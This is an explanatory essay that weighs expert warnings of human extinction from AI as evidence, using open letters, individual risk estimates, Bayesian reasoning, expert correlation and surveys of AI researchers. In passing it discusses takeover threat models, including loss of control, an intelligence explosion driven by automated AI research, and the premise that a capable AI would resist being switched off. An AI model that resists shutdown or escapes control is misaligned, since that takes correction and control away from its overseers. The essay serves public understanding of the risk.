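# Expert warnings of human extinction from AI: how good are they as evidence?

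## What have prominent AI researchers warned of, and what would prove them right or wrong?

Some of the best-known researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) say publicly that the technology could lead to human extinction. The idea is as old as the field. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* quotes Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, saying in 1951 that people should expect intelligent machines "to take control" at some stage. For decades afterwards, few people outside a small research community discussed the idea.

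Two open statements warning about AI appeared ten weeks apart in the spring of 2023. Yoshua Bengio signed both, and Geoffrey Hinton signed the later one. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Yann LeCun, who thinks they are wrong about extinction. Because the three laureates disagree, a reader who cannot judge the technical arguments cannot simply defer to them.

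Here, a warning is a public claim by a scientist or group that a technology may cause grave harm, and extinction risk is the probability that humanity dies out. Warnings about AI tend to combine a claim about probability (how likely extinction is, and by when), a claim about priority (how much attention the danger deserves compared with other problems), and a demand for action. People can accept one of these and reject the others. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) model how much a benevolent planner would pay to avoid extinction, and they conclude that even a low probability justifies heavy spending on AI safety. An economist who accepts that argument could sign a statement that the danger deserves priority while thinking extinction very unlikely.

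### The statements, from 2023 to 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, opened the series with a letter dated 22 March 2023. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree quickly. Elon Musk signed, as did Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* dates Bengio's signature to 29 March. By August 2026 the letter had 31,810 signatures. Time reported that the leaders of the AI companies did not sign.

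That letter makes a precise demand but supports it with loose claims. The signers wrote that AI systems able to compete with humans "can pose profound risks to society and humanity", and they raised the gravest possibilities as questions, such as whether we should risk losing control of our civilisation. The letter does not use the word "extinction". AI Impacts noted that no moratorium had followed by the end of 2023. No disaster followed within the six months either, but this is not a failed prediction, because the signers had not predicted a disaster by any date.

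When people speak of experts warning of extinction, most have in mind a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, published on 30 May 2023. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. DailyAI reported 350 signers at launch. This time the company heads did sign: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) adds that staff verified signatories by email or personal contact, and that leaders from Meta had not signed. Its *Statement on AI Risk* also lists "Other Notable Figures", including a climate scientist, a congressman and Bill Gates. Their signatures show that concern had spread, but they have no special knowledge of AI.

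On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released the next big statement, the Statement on Superintelligence, which was more demanding. Its signers call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signers on the first day, including Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon. The Future of Life Institute had almost 65,000 within the month, and its site later showed 134,015. Members of the public can sign, so the total measures popular support better than it measures expert opinion.

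Extinction appears in the announcement of that statement, at the end of a list of harms that starts with economic displacement, but not in the statement itself. The signers also disagree a little about what they signed. Russell says it is neither a ban nor a moratorium in the usual sense, only a requirement for adequate safety measures, while Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, says that "experts want to ban it".

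"Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development "if it ever becomes necessary", in the words of Fortune (2026). Its signers were all employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. A copy of the list made on launch day by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, gives 1,224 a day later, and the programmer Willison gives 1,324 by early August. The signers do not ask anyone to slow development yet. They write that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that it is hard to predict how much this would speed up progress.

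In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, said that AI could kill all humans, and several well-known colleagues backed him. One of them, Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Later that month, more than 100 experts signed a letter asking for independent oversight of the leading AI companies, according to *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026).

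*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) is the most detailed document of that month. Its 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. At least five of them had also signed the one-sentence 2023 statement, so the two documents are not independent evidence. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as AI-driven progress so fast that advances which would otherwise take years arrive in months or less. Unlike the open letters, it describes a mechanism, in which AI systems take over AI research, the enlarged workforce produces better systems, and those systems enlarge the workforce again.

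Whether that loop speeds up or dies away depends on *r*, the returns to research effort. Each advance adds to the automated workforce, but the next advance is harder to find. When *r* is 1, these effects cancel and progress continues at the same rate. Progress fades if *r* is below 1 and accelerates for as long as *r* stays above 1. The paper uses estimates by Ho and Whitfill, whose central values lie between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. If *r* held at those levels after full automation and nothing else slowed research, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, and a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

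Much depends on that "if". Chan and colleagues call the data limited and the model stylised. They find mixed evidence on whether a shortage of computing power for experiments would stop the process, and they have no direct evidence on how much slow steps, such as training runs of three months or more, would delay it. They mention extinction once in the main argument, as the most extreme outcome that a loss of control could "potentially" lead to. They call on governments to find out how far companies have automated their own research, develop ways to steer and constrain an explosion, and prepare society for one.

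The latest large letter is dated 13 October 2026. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that around 400 scientists from 34 countries, again including Hinton and Bengio, asked for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks and keep a register of serious incidents. They could cite a series of real incidents from that year. The demands have become narrower and more technical since spring 2023, and the claims behind them have become easier to check.

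### Why nothing can settle the 2023 sentence

The extinction statement of May 2023 calls for mitigating the risk to be a priority, but it gives no probability, date or mechanism. It presupposes that the risk is large enough to act on, but someone who puts it at 1 per cent and someone who puts it at 50 per cent could both sincerely sign it. The 350 signatures therefore do not support any particular figure.

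Events can't refute the statement either. If humanity is flourishing in 2100, a signer can say that the danger was real and that precautions, or luck, averted it. Only extinction would settle the matter. The signers weren't trying to evade refutation. The Center wrote that it wanted a succinct text to "open up discussion" and to make it common knowledge that many experts took the most severe risks seriously. Including a number would have lost signatures from people whose own estimates were higher or lower.

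The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* compares priorities, so it is a mistake to read a number into it. The Center's own press release was headlined "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", which makes the statement sound like a comparison of how large the risks are. The Center has since changed the title of the statement's page as well, but the sentence itself is the same.

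### What individual researchers have estimated

Probability estimates come from individuals. They are known as "p(doom)", which according to Growiec and Prettner typically means the probability of human extinction within the 21st century. A conditional version is the probability of extinction if AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives. In practice, people often use the term to mean something else. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows recovery, and existential when humanity could never recover its full potential. A permanent dictatorship over billions of people would be existential by that definition, but it would not be extinction.

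Hinton gave the figure below on BBC radio, Bengio gave his to the Australian broadcaster ABC, and Amodei gave his at a conference held by the news site Axios. AI Impacts collected the figures given by the decision theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, Christiano, and two researchers who call themselves AI optimists.

| Who | When | Estimate | Outcome meant | Time span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | by 2023 | "roughly certain" | everybody dies, if someone builds a powerful AI with current techniques | none stated |
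| Amodei | September 2025 | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none stated |
| Bengio | July 2023 | about 20% | it "turns out catastrophic" | none stated |
| Hinton | December 2024 | 10–20% | human extinction | 30 years |
| Christiano | by 2023 | 10–20% | human extinction | none stated |
| Two AI optimists | by 2023 | about 1% | catastrophic AI takeover | none stated |
| LeCun | October 2024 | no figure | dismissed talk of an existential threat as "complete B.S." | none stated |

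Most of the rows cannot be compared with one another. Amodei's 25 per cent is for things going "really, really badly", which may include outcomes that most people survive. If so, his extinction risk could be well below Hinton's 10 to 20 per cent. Christiano's remark of September 2026 does not usefully update his earlier figure, because it concerns a different outcome (loss of control), gives a vague date and has no number. The spread of estimates, from 1 per cent to near certainty, is also a reason to doubt them. AI Impacts contrasts AI with the Manhattan Project, where physicists worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere and had enough theory to calculate that it almost certainly would not. AI researchers have no agreed method for calculating the risk from AI.

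Hinton's estimate is the best specified of the set because it gives an outcome and a period, but time will hardly test it. He put the chance that humanity would be alive and well at the end of 2054 at 80 to 90 per cent. LeCun would presumably have put it close to 100, so survival would favour him only slightly. Spread evenly over thirty years, Hinton's range comes to a 0.35 to 0.74 per cent risk of extinction a year, so survival since December 2024 is almost no evidence either way. Survival would count heavily against Yudkowsky, but only once somebody had built a machine as powerful as the one he has in mind, by the methods he was talking about.

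### Researchers who refused or objected

A missing signature is weak evidence of dissent. Meta's leaders did not sign the May 2023 statement, but its chief scientist signed "Pacing the Frontier" three years later. Open objections are more informative, and critics dispute different parts of the warnings.

Time reported that many people thought the six-month pause implausible, but that objection concerns feasibility, not the danger itself. Other critics disputed the pause letter's priorities. The letter's first footnote cites a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues as part of the "extensive research" behind its claims. Within days of the letter's release, the four researchers publicly rejected it, saying that it dwelt on hypothetical future systems and passed over the harm that companies were already doing with existing ones. Heidy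 Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who formerly worked on safety at OpenAI, made a related objection in November 2026. She worries that someone will use AI models to operate nuclear systems, where they could cause catastrophic failures. She says that people often discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence, while concrete technical dangers need rigorous evaluation, according to Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*, a Romanian summary of interviews in WIRED. These objections don't show that extinction is improbable, but they do put the burden of proof on the people who warn of it. The lack of an agreed method for calculating the risk supports Khlaaf's criticism.

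LeCun disputes the probability of extinction. He did not sign the October 2026 letter, and he has argued that the year's security incidents mainly reflect engineering failures rather than existential risk, as CNA reports. Of the objections, his bears most directly on how likely extinction is, and he won the same prize as Hinton and Bengio for the same body of work. But his position has the same weakness as their warnings, because another decade without a catastrophe would not prove him right.

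Reaction outside the field has also been mixed. The Pentagon rejected the September 2026 warning, according to Constantin (2026) in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*. Associated Press' *A Look at AI Doomsday Scenarios* (2026) describes a debate over the scenarios' plausibility that intensified after several executives endorsed slowing down. In May 2023, the Los Angeles Times (2023) asked whether the extinction statement was a marketing ploy. The question is fair, but the signatories' motives don't determine whether the statement is true.

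### What can stand in for the missing outcome

People can check ordinary warnings without special knowledge. Suppose a mechanic tells a customer that her car's gearbox has a 20 per cent chance of failing within the year. She can find out how often such gearboxes fail. If 10 out of 200 cars of that model had a gearbox failure last year, the base rate, meaning the share of cases in a group where the outcome occurred, is 5 per cent. The group she uses is called the reference class, and the base rate depends on which one she picks. If 6 of the 40 cars of that model with more than 150,000 kilometres had a failure, the rate for that group is 15 per cent. Both figures are correct, and she has to decide which group her car belongs to.

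She can also check the mechanic's record. Of the cars he gave a 20 per cent chance of breaking down, she can count whether about one in five did break down. The match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur is called calibration. She cannot judge him by this one gearbox, since a forecast of 20 per cent allows for either result.

Readers can't test extinction warnings against base rates or forecasters' track records. Humanity has never died out, so the base rate is zero in every reference class of past human dangers, whatever the true risk is. Nobody has a record of extinction forecasts whose dates have passed, so readers have to use substitutes for both checks.

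Scientists have raised alarms about many technologies, including some of their own, and in most of those cases the outcome is now known. The share of warnings that proved true is a kind of base rate, although it depends on the reference class, as it did with the gearboxes. The class could include all public alarms about technology or only the much smaller number raised by the inventors.

Researchers' past forecasts can help show how well calibrated they are. Hinton, LeCun and their colleagues have predicted what machines would be able to do and by when, and some of those dates have passed. A poor record on such forecasts would be a reason to discount a researcher's confidence about extinction, though a good record would not prove the researcher right.

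Some predictions can be tested before any extinction would occur, and the recent documents contain more of these than the 2023 statements did. Hardin says leading experts believe superintelligence is less than ten years away, which can be checked by the mid-2030s. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations suggesting that AI will be able to carry out months-long AI research projects by the middle of 2028. Their whole argument also depends on measurable quantities, above all the value of *r* and the amount of computing power that experiments need as systems grow. AI companies hold much of the necessary data, and Chan and colleagues want governments to obtain it, which would help others check their claim. A correct forecast for 2028 would support the first step of the argument, from today's systems to automated research. The later steps, to an intelligence explosion, then loss of control,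 then extinction, would each still need separate evidence.

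## How much should a warning, and a long list of signatures, change a reader's estimate?

Before the mechanic says anything about her gearbox, the customer's best estimate that it will fail within the year is the base rate for her model of car, 5 per cent. How much his warning should change that estimate depends on how often he warns owners whose gearboxes will fail, and how often he warns the rest. Suppose he warns 90 per cent of the first group and 30 per cent of the second. Among 2,000 cars of that model, 100 will fail, and he warns 90 of their owners. He also warns 570 of the other 1,900. Of his 660 warnings, 90 come true, which is about 14 per cent. His warning should therefore nearly triple the customer's estimate, but her gearbox will probably still last the year.

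A more nervous mechanic might catch just as many failing gearboxes but also warn 75 per cent of the owners whose gearboxes are sound. Only 6 per cent of his 1,515 warnings would come true. A customer would learn almost nothing from his warning, even if it were worded exactly like the first mechanic's.

### Bayes' rule for a warning

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, generalises this arithmetic. Let H be the hypothesis that a danger is real and W the event that an expert warns of it, and write P(H | W) for the probability of H given W. The probability that H and W are both true equals P(W) × P(H | W), and it also equals P(H) × P(W | H). The same holds with not-H in place of H. Dividing the equation for H by the equation for not-H removes P(W) and leaves:

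P(H | W) / P(not-H | W) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(W | H) / P(W | not-H)]

The odds of danger after a warning are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the warning is if the danger is real than if it is not. A probability of 5 per cent means odds of 1 to 19. If a warning is 90 per cent likely when the danger is real and 30 per cent likely when it is not, the ratio is 3 and the odds rise to 3 to 19, or about 14 per cent. The nervous mechanic's ratio of 1.2 raises the same starting odds to 1.2 to 19, or about 6 per cent.

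A warning should multiply a reader's odds of real danger by the chance of a warning if the danger is real, divided by the chance of a warning if it isn't. Since the first chance can't exceed 1, the ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the second. If half of all experts would warn even when there was no real danger, an expert's warning at most doubles the odds, however sincere and learned the expert is.

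Experts respond to present evidence and cannot see whether extinction will happen, so their warnings bear on how dangerous the situation is. A reader must then work out what that means for the risk of extinction. Suppose she thinks the danger is either grave, with a 20 per cent risk of extinction, or slight, with a 0.1 per cent risk, and gives "grave" a 5 per cent chance. Her overall estimate of extinction risk is then about 1.1 per cent. A warning that is three times as likely if the danger is grave as if it is slight raises the chance of "grave" to 14 per cent and her overall estimate to 2.8 per cent. If the warning is only 1.2 times as likely, her overall estimate rises to 1.3 per cent.

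The May 2023 extinction statement suggests that AI researchers would warn fairly readily even if the risk were slight, since it gives no probability and takes a minute to sign. Fewer would in that case make a precise claim, or one that lost them a job or a friendship, so such claims are better evidence.

The absence of a warning is also evidence. If the careful mechanic had said nothing, the customer's estimate should have dropped from 5 per cent to about 0.7 per cent. A reader who gives expert warnings a lot of weight must therefore also find their absence reassuring, including in the decades when few AI researchers spoke of extinction. Readers who have followed the subject for years also risk counting the same testimony twice, because they probably formed their prior partly by listening to the people who later signed the letters.

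### What 350 names show

Readers of an open letter usually see only the people who agreed with it. Suppose a field has 10,000 researchers. If the danger were slight, 5 per cent of them would still worry about it, because people differ in temperament and in how they read evidence. If it were grave, 20 per cent would worry. Organisers who want 350 signatures could find them among the 500 worried researchers in the first case or the 2,000 in the second, so the letter is only weak evidence that the danger is grave.

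Suppose 500 researchers in a field would be worried enough to sign a warning if the danger were slight, and 2,000 if it were grave. To collect 350 signatures, organisers would need 70 per cent of the worried researchers in the first case and 17.5 per cent in the second. If they have an 80 per cent chance of succeeding in the first case and are certain to succeed in the second, the likelihood ratio is 1.25, which raises a reader's estimate that the danger is grave from 5 per cent to about 6. A letter with 600 names from this field would be much stronger evidence, because only 500 people would sign if the danger were slight. The length of a list matters only in comparison with the number of people who would sign even if the danger were slight. That number is larger in a larger field, and larger still when organisers accept signatures from outside it.

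Suppose that a pollster picks 20 of the 10,000 researchers at random and all of them answer. Each worried answer is four times as probable if the danger is grave as if it is not (20 per cent against 5). Each unworried answer is 0.84 times as probable (80 per cent against 95). If four of the 20 are worried, the combined ratio is 4⁴ × 0.84¹⁶, or about 16, and a reader who started at 5 per cent should move to 46 per cent. If only one is worried, her estimate should fall below 1 per cent. Twenty answers from a random sample can be far stronger evidence than 350 volunteered signatures. Surveys that put one question to a whole field are valuable for this reason, provided that worried people are not much more likely to reply.

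No letter's organiser selected the three Turing laureates, Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, and the first two warn of extinction. With the invented percentages above, two worried researchers out of three give a ratio of about 13, which would raise a reader's estimate from 5 per cent to 41 per cent. This is the best case a believer can make from a handful of names, but it has weaknesses. The reader may have noticed this trio because two of its members spoke out, when she could have looked at other prizewinners or at department heads. The calculation is also right only if Hinton and Bengio reached their views independently. If she counts them as a single opinion against LeCun's, the ratio falls to 3.4 and her estimate to 15 per cent.

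### Why hundreds of experts can be worth two

When experts make the same mistake for the same reason, adding more of them doesn't cancel it out. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group of dependent sources carries only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. The simplest case is easy to derive. Suppose each expert's estimate misses the truth by an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two experts have correlation ρ. The average of *n* such estimates has an error variance of σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*. The average of *m* independent estimates has a variance of σ² / *m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent experts:

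*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a study of AI systems used as judges, rewrites this as 1 / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*). As *n* grows, (1 − ρ)/*n* approaches zero, so the effective number approaches 1/ρ.

| Experts who agree | Effective number if ρ = 0.1 | Effective number if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 8.5 | 2.0 |
| 350 | 9.7 | 2.0 |
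| 31,810 | 10.0 | 2.0 |

If the errors of the extinction statement's 350 signers have a correlation of only 0.1, their signatures provide about as much evidence as 10 independent experts would, and the first 50 signatures provide most of it. At a correlation of 0.5, all 350 provide about as much as two independent experts. The pause letter's 31,810 signatures would hardly raise either figure, even if every signer were an expert.

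The same ceiling applies to Bayesian updating. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) gives a model in which the evidential weight of a large group of equally correlated experts approaches 1/ρ times the weight of one member. Suppose each signature had a likelihood ratio of 1.2, and a reader began with an estimate of 5 per cent that the danger is grave. If she treated all 350 signatures as independent, the combined ratio would be 28 digits long and she would become practically certain. If they were worth only two independent signatures, her estimate would rise to 7 per cent, and if they were worth ten, to about 24. Even these figures are too high, because they correct for correlation but not for selection, and so treat the signers as the only people anyone asked.

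Correlated experts are also all wrong together far more often than most people would expect. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates panels of 14 advisers who are each right 70 per cent of the time. If they are independent, all 14 are wrong together on about one question in 20 million. If a shared random influence gives them a correlation of 0.2, this rises to about one in 2,000, and at 0.5 to about one in 66. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured the effect in nine real AI models that each judged 1,000 items. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one.

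Human experts' forecasts are also correlated. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) describes a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its yearly advertising pages from the same five pieces of information. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. In other studies the paper cites, the correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and from 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. These figures can't go straight into the formula above, because they are correlations between forecasts, and ρ is the correlation between errors. The correlation between errors is usually lower, since good forecasts resemble one another partly because they all resemble the truth. For extinction, nobody can measure it, because measuring errors requires known outcomes.

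Readers can examine why experts agree. In Broomell and Budescu's model, each expert forms an opinion by weighing a set of cues and adding some random error. Opinions converge when experts give the cues similar weights, and above all when the cues point to the same conclusion. AI researchers mostly read the same papers and see the same test results. Many of their arguments for extinction risk also share premises, such as the claim that a highly capable system would resist being switched off. If that premise is false, everyone who relies on it is making the same mistake.

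Shared training also correlates experts' judgements, because researchers who learned from the same few teachers tend to pick up the same sense of which problems are serious. This applies to sceptics as well. Deference adds to the correlation. A researcher who has not studied the question may reasonably defer to Hinton, who has thought about it more, and sign because he did, so her signature largely repeats his. Organisers who want to persuade should therefore look for signatories outside their usual circle. Broomell and Budescu report Hogarth's 1978 finding that a group gains more from new members who lower its average correlation than from those who are individually the most accurate.

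### Goldman's test, and his critics

Philosophers have worked on the same problem from the layperson's side. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can justifiably trust one of two experts who contradict each other, when she can't assess the subject for herself. He lists five kinds of evidence she might use:

- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against their rivals' views
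- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what other experts think of their competence, including formal credentials
- their interests and biases
- their past track records

None of the five is easy to use. Goldman calls most of an expert's premises esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot check them. She can still notice in a debate that one side keeps answering objections while the other never does, but this is weak evidence of greater expertise, and a polished speaker can fake it. An expert's interests are easier to discover. Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of those with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those with drug-company sponsors. But a bias shared by a whole discipline, such as a habit of overstating results to attract funding, is much harder for an outsider to detect.

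He thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, because a claim that only experts can judge today can become obvious to anyone later. Few people can work out now whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will know. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right has shown expertise that a novice can verify. For warnings of extinction, a novice can only check how the same experts did on other predictions.

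On numbers, Goldman gives a short proof. Suppose expert X believes H and so does expert Y. The likelihood ratio for both beliefs together is the ratio for X's belief multiplied by a second ratio:

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

If Y follows X blindly, both probabilities are 1, so the second ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds nothing. The ratio is also 1 if Y agrees with X 80 per cent of the time whether or not X is right. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. To add anything, Y must be more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. If Y reviews X's reasoning and agrees 80 per cent of the time when it is sound and 60 per cent when it isn't, the second ratio is 1.33. If X's belief alone had a ratio of 3, the two together then have a ratio of 4.

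Goldman accepts that near-unanimous agreement among scientists may justify siding with the majority, because scientists often criticise one another and a novice may therefore presume some independence. He objects to using a head count to settle a divided question, because the smaller camp may be more reliable or may contain people who think more independently. He adds that if creationists outnumbered evolutionary biologists, a novice would still have no good reason to prefer creationism.

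David Coady (*When experts disagree*, 2006) rejects the principle that an opinion adds no evidence if it depends on someone else's. He argues that Goldman's formal proof rests on an illegitimate assumption and that Goldman's examples are unconvincing, and he gives a qualified defence of siding with the majority of experts. He concedes part of Goldman's case, which he explains through the economics of information cascades, where people copy those who chose before them and stop using their own information.

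Jennifer Lackey went further in 2013, concluding that we can do without a special rule about dependence. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* sets out Lackey's case with a logic exam. Anna and Beth give different answers, and Chad copies Beth. If Chad first checked Beth's working, or even satisfied himself that she is good at logic, his copying is some evidence that her answer is right. If he copied blindly, he was not their equal in reasoning, so his opinion would not count anyway.

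Barnett replies with a case in which everybody is equally competent. Dawn tells the sex of chickens by their head movements, while millions of other people do it by the way the birds strut. Both methods are 90 per cent reliable, and nobody ever misapplies them. Dawn says that a particular chicken is female, and the millions say that it is male. An onlooker should be about 50 per cent confident in each answer, since exactly one method has failed and there is no reason to suspect either more. The millions all use the same method, so their agreement counts only once. Barnett's rule is that a further opinion adds nothing if an observer who knew the first could have predicted it with certainty.

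Barnett's rule seems the most useful one for reading a list of signatures. It also accounts for Lackey's correct point that a person who checks an argument before endorsing it contributes something, because the check could have gone the other way. Employees of organisations that exist to reduce AI risk can almost be predicted to sign, so their signatures add little. Meta's leaders did not sign the 2023 statement, so it was more surprising when Meta's chief scientist signed "Pacing the Frontier", though the claim he endorsed was weaker.

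Dellsén (2021), in *Consensus versus Unanimity*, argues that a consensus with some dissenters is often stronger evidence for a layperson than unanimity. His example is the roughly 97 per cent of climate scientists who accept human-caused warming. In *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, he also defends the ideal that experts should judge the evidence for themselves instead of deferring to others. People in AI openly contradict a Turing laureate, so the field is probably not full of people who simply defer. But AI researchers have nothing like a 97 per cent consensus on extinction for the dissent to strengthen. Disagreement also doesn't prove that experts are usefully independent, because in Broomell and Budescu's model they also disagree more when they are careless. The spread of published estimates, from 1 per cent to near certainty, could reflect either independent thought or guesswork.

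### When to act on a warning that is probably false

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates disagreement about what is true from disagreement about what to do. A person can think a warning is probably wrong and still be right to act on it. Suppose a failed gearbox would cost the customer £3,000 and a service now would prevent the failure. At the base rate of 5 per cent, the service is worth up to £150 to her. After the careful mechanic's warning, it is worth about £410. She should then pay £300 for it, but not £600, even though there is an 86 per cent chance that her gearbox is fine. After the nervous mechanic's warning, the service is worth only about £180, so she should not pay £300.

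A precaution is worth taking when the probability of harm is higher than the precaution's cost divided by the loss it would prevent. The careful mechanic's warning should therefore change the customer's decision only if the service costs between £150 and £410. At a lower price she should buy it even without the warning, and at a higher price she should refuse it despite the warning. If the service stopped only half of all failures, she should refuse to pay £300 even after the warning, because the money would buy half as much protection.

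With extinction, the potential loss is so large that the threshold can be very low. Growiec and Prettner's argument for heavy spending on AI safety depends on this. Suppose some regulation would remove a hundredth of the extinction risk for the reader whose estimate rose from 1.1 to 2.8 per cent. With 8 billion people alive, she would expect it to save about 0.9 million lives on average before the warning and 2.25 million after it. If the regulation also delayed medical advances by a year, causing 1.5 million deaths, the warning would move her from opposing it to supporting it, even though she still thinks humanity has a 97 per cent chance of surviving. If it delayed them by five years, causing 7.5 million deaths, she should oppose it even after the warning. These figures are all invented, but anyone who proposes a precaution with serious downsides implicitly relies on estimates of this kind.

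If the loss from extinction includes all the future generations it would prevent, it is far more than 8 billion lives, and almost any sacrifice by people now alive would be justified. But the same reasoning supports expensive precautions against any extinction story with a probability above zero, including stories that nobody takes seriously. Society cannot pay for all of them, so it has to compare how much each precaution reduces the risk, and that comparison depends on how good the evidence is.

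Enormous stakes also don't justify a precaution that increases the overall risk. If a pause leads careful companies to stop work and careless ones to take the lead, it could add more to the risk of extinction than it removes. The pause would then be a bad idea however much humanity's survival is worth, because that value counts equally for and against it. Opponents of a pause have to show that this would happen, and supporters have to show that it would not.

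Some demands in the open letters would require people to give up much more than others, so the same estimate of the danger can justify some of them and not others. A register of serious AI incidents, which scientists asked for in October 2026, would require little sacrifice, so a low probability of catastrophe is enough to justify it. A prohibition on superintelligence would give up whatever benefits the technology might bring. Justifying it requires a higher probability of catastrophe, or good evidence that the prohibition would remove a large part of the risk.

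## Do the signatories speak for their field, and why do people sign?

Most AI researchers have never signed a warning about extinction, but surveys give good evidence of what they think. Katja Grace has led four since 2016, and she defends their methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The latest ran in December 2024 and came out in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, reports that 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. The signatories of the May 2023 statement therefore speak for a large part of their field when they say that the danger deserves attention, while people who call for slower development speak for about a third of it.

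### What researchers say when somebody asks them

In October 2023 Grace's team wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, which was everyone it could find contact details for. Of these, 2,778 (15 per cent) took part. The questions were almost the same as in 2016 and 2022 (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023), so the answers can be compared over time. The team asked about half of the respondents how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer among these 1,321 people was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, discussed below.

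Newspapers reported this as a 5 per cent chance that AI "could wipe out humanity", in the words of Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. But the question also covered disempowerment, which people could survive, so a respondent who answered 5 per cent may have thought the chance of extinction itself was 1 per cent.

For the December 2024 round, the team sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10 per cent. It analysed 1,580 of these after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the same question had doubled to 10 per cent, while the mean had risen only slightly, to 18.3 per cent. Opinion probably changed less than the median did. Most people answer such questions in round numbers, and few choose anything between 5 and 10, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 when a small share of respondents moves up. In 2023,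 Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the wording. In 2024, 51 per cent did, which is at the top of that range.

Portfolio reports that 72 per cent of respondents in 2024 wanted more research on AI safety. But when they had to choose the global pace of development that would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 per cent chose a faster pace, 34 per cent a slower one and 29 per cent the current one. Only 9 per cent chose a much slower pace, up from 5 per cent a year earlier. Signatories of the March 2023 pause letter had asked for a pause that few researchers favoured, even among those who saw a serious risk.

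Extinction is not their greatest worry either. In the same survey, 83 per cent thought that AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 per cent for a powerful AI with badly set goals. In another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3 per cent named existential risk when asked an open question about their main concern. These results are compatible with a median of 10 per cent, as Portfolio points out. But someone who really believed that AI had a one in ten chance of killing everyone would surely rank that above false information. Some respondents probably had disempowerment or a distant century in mind, and others may have given a number that doesn't affect the rest of their thinking.

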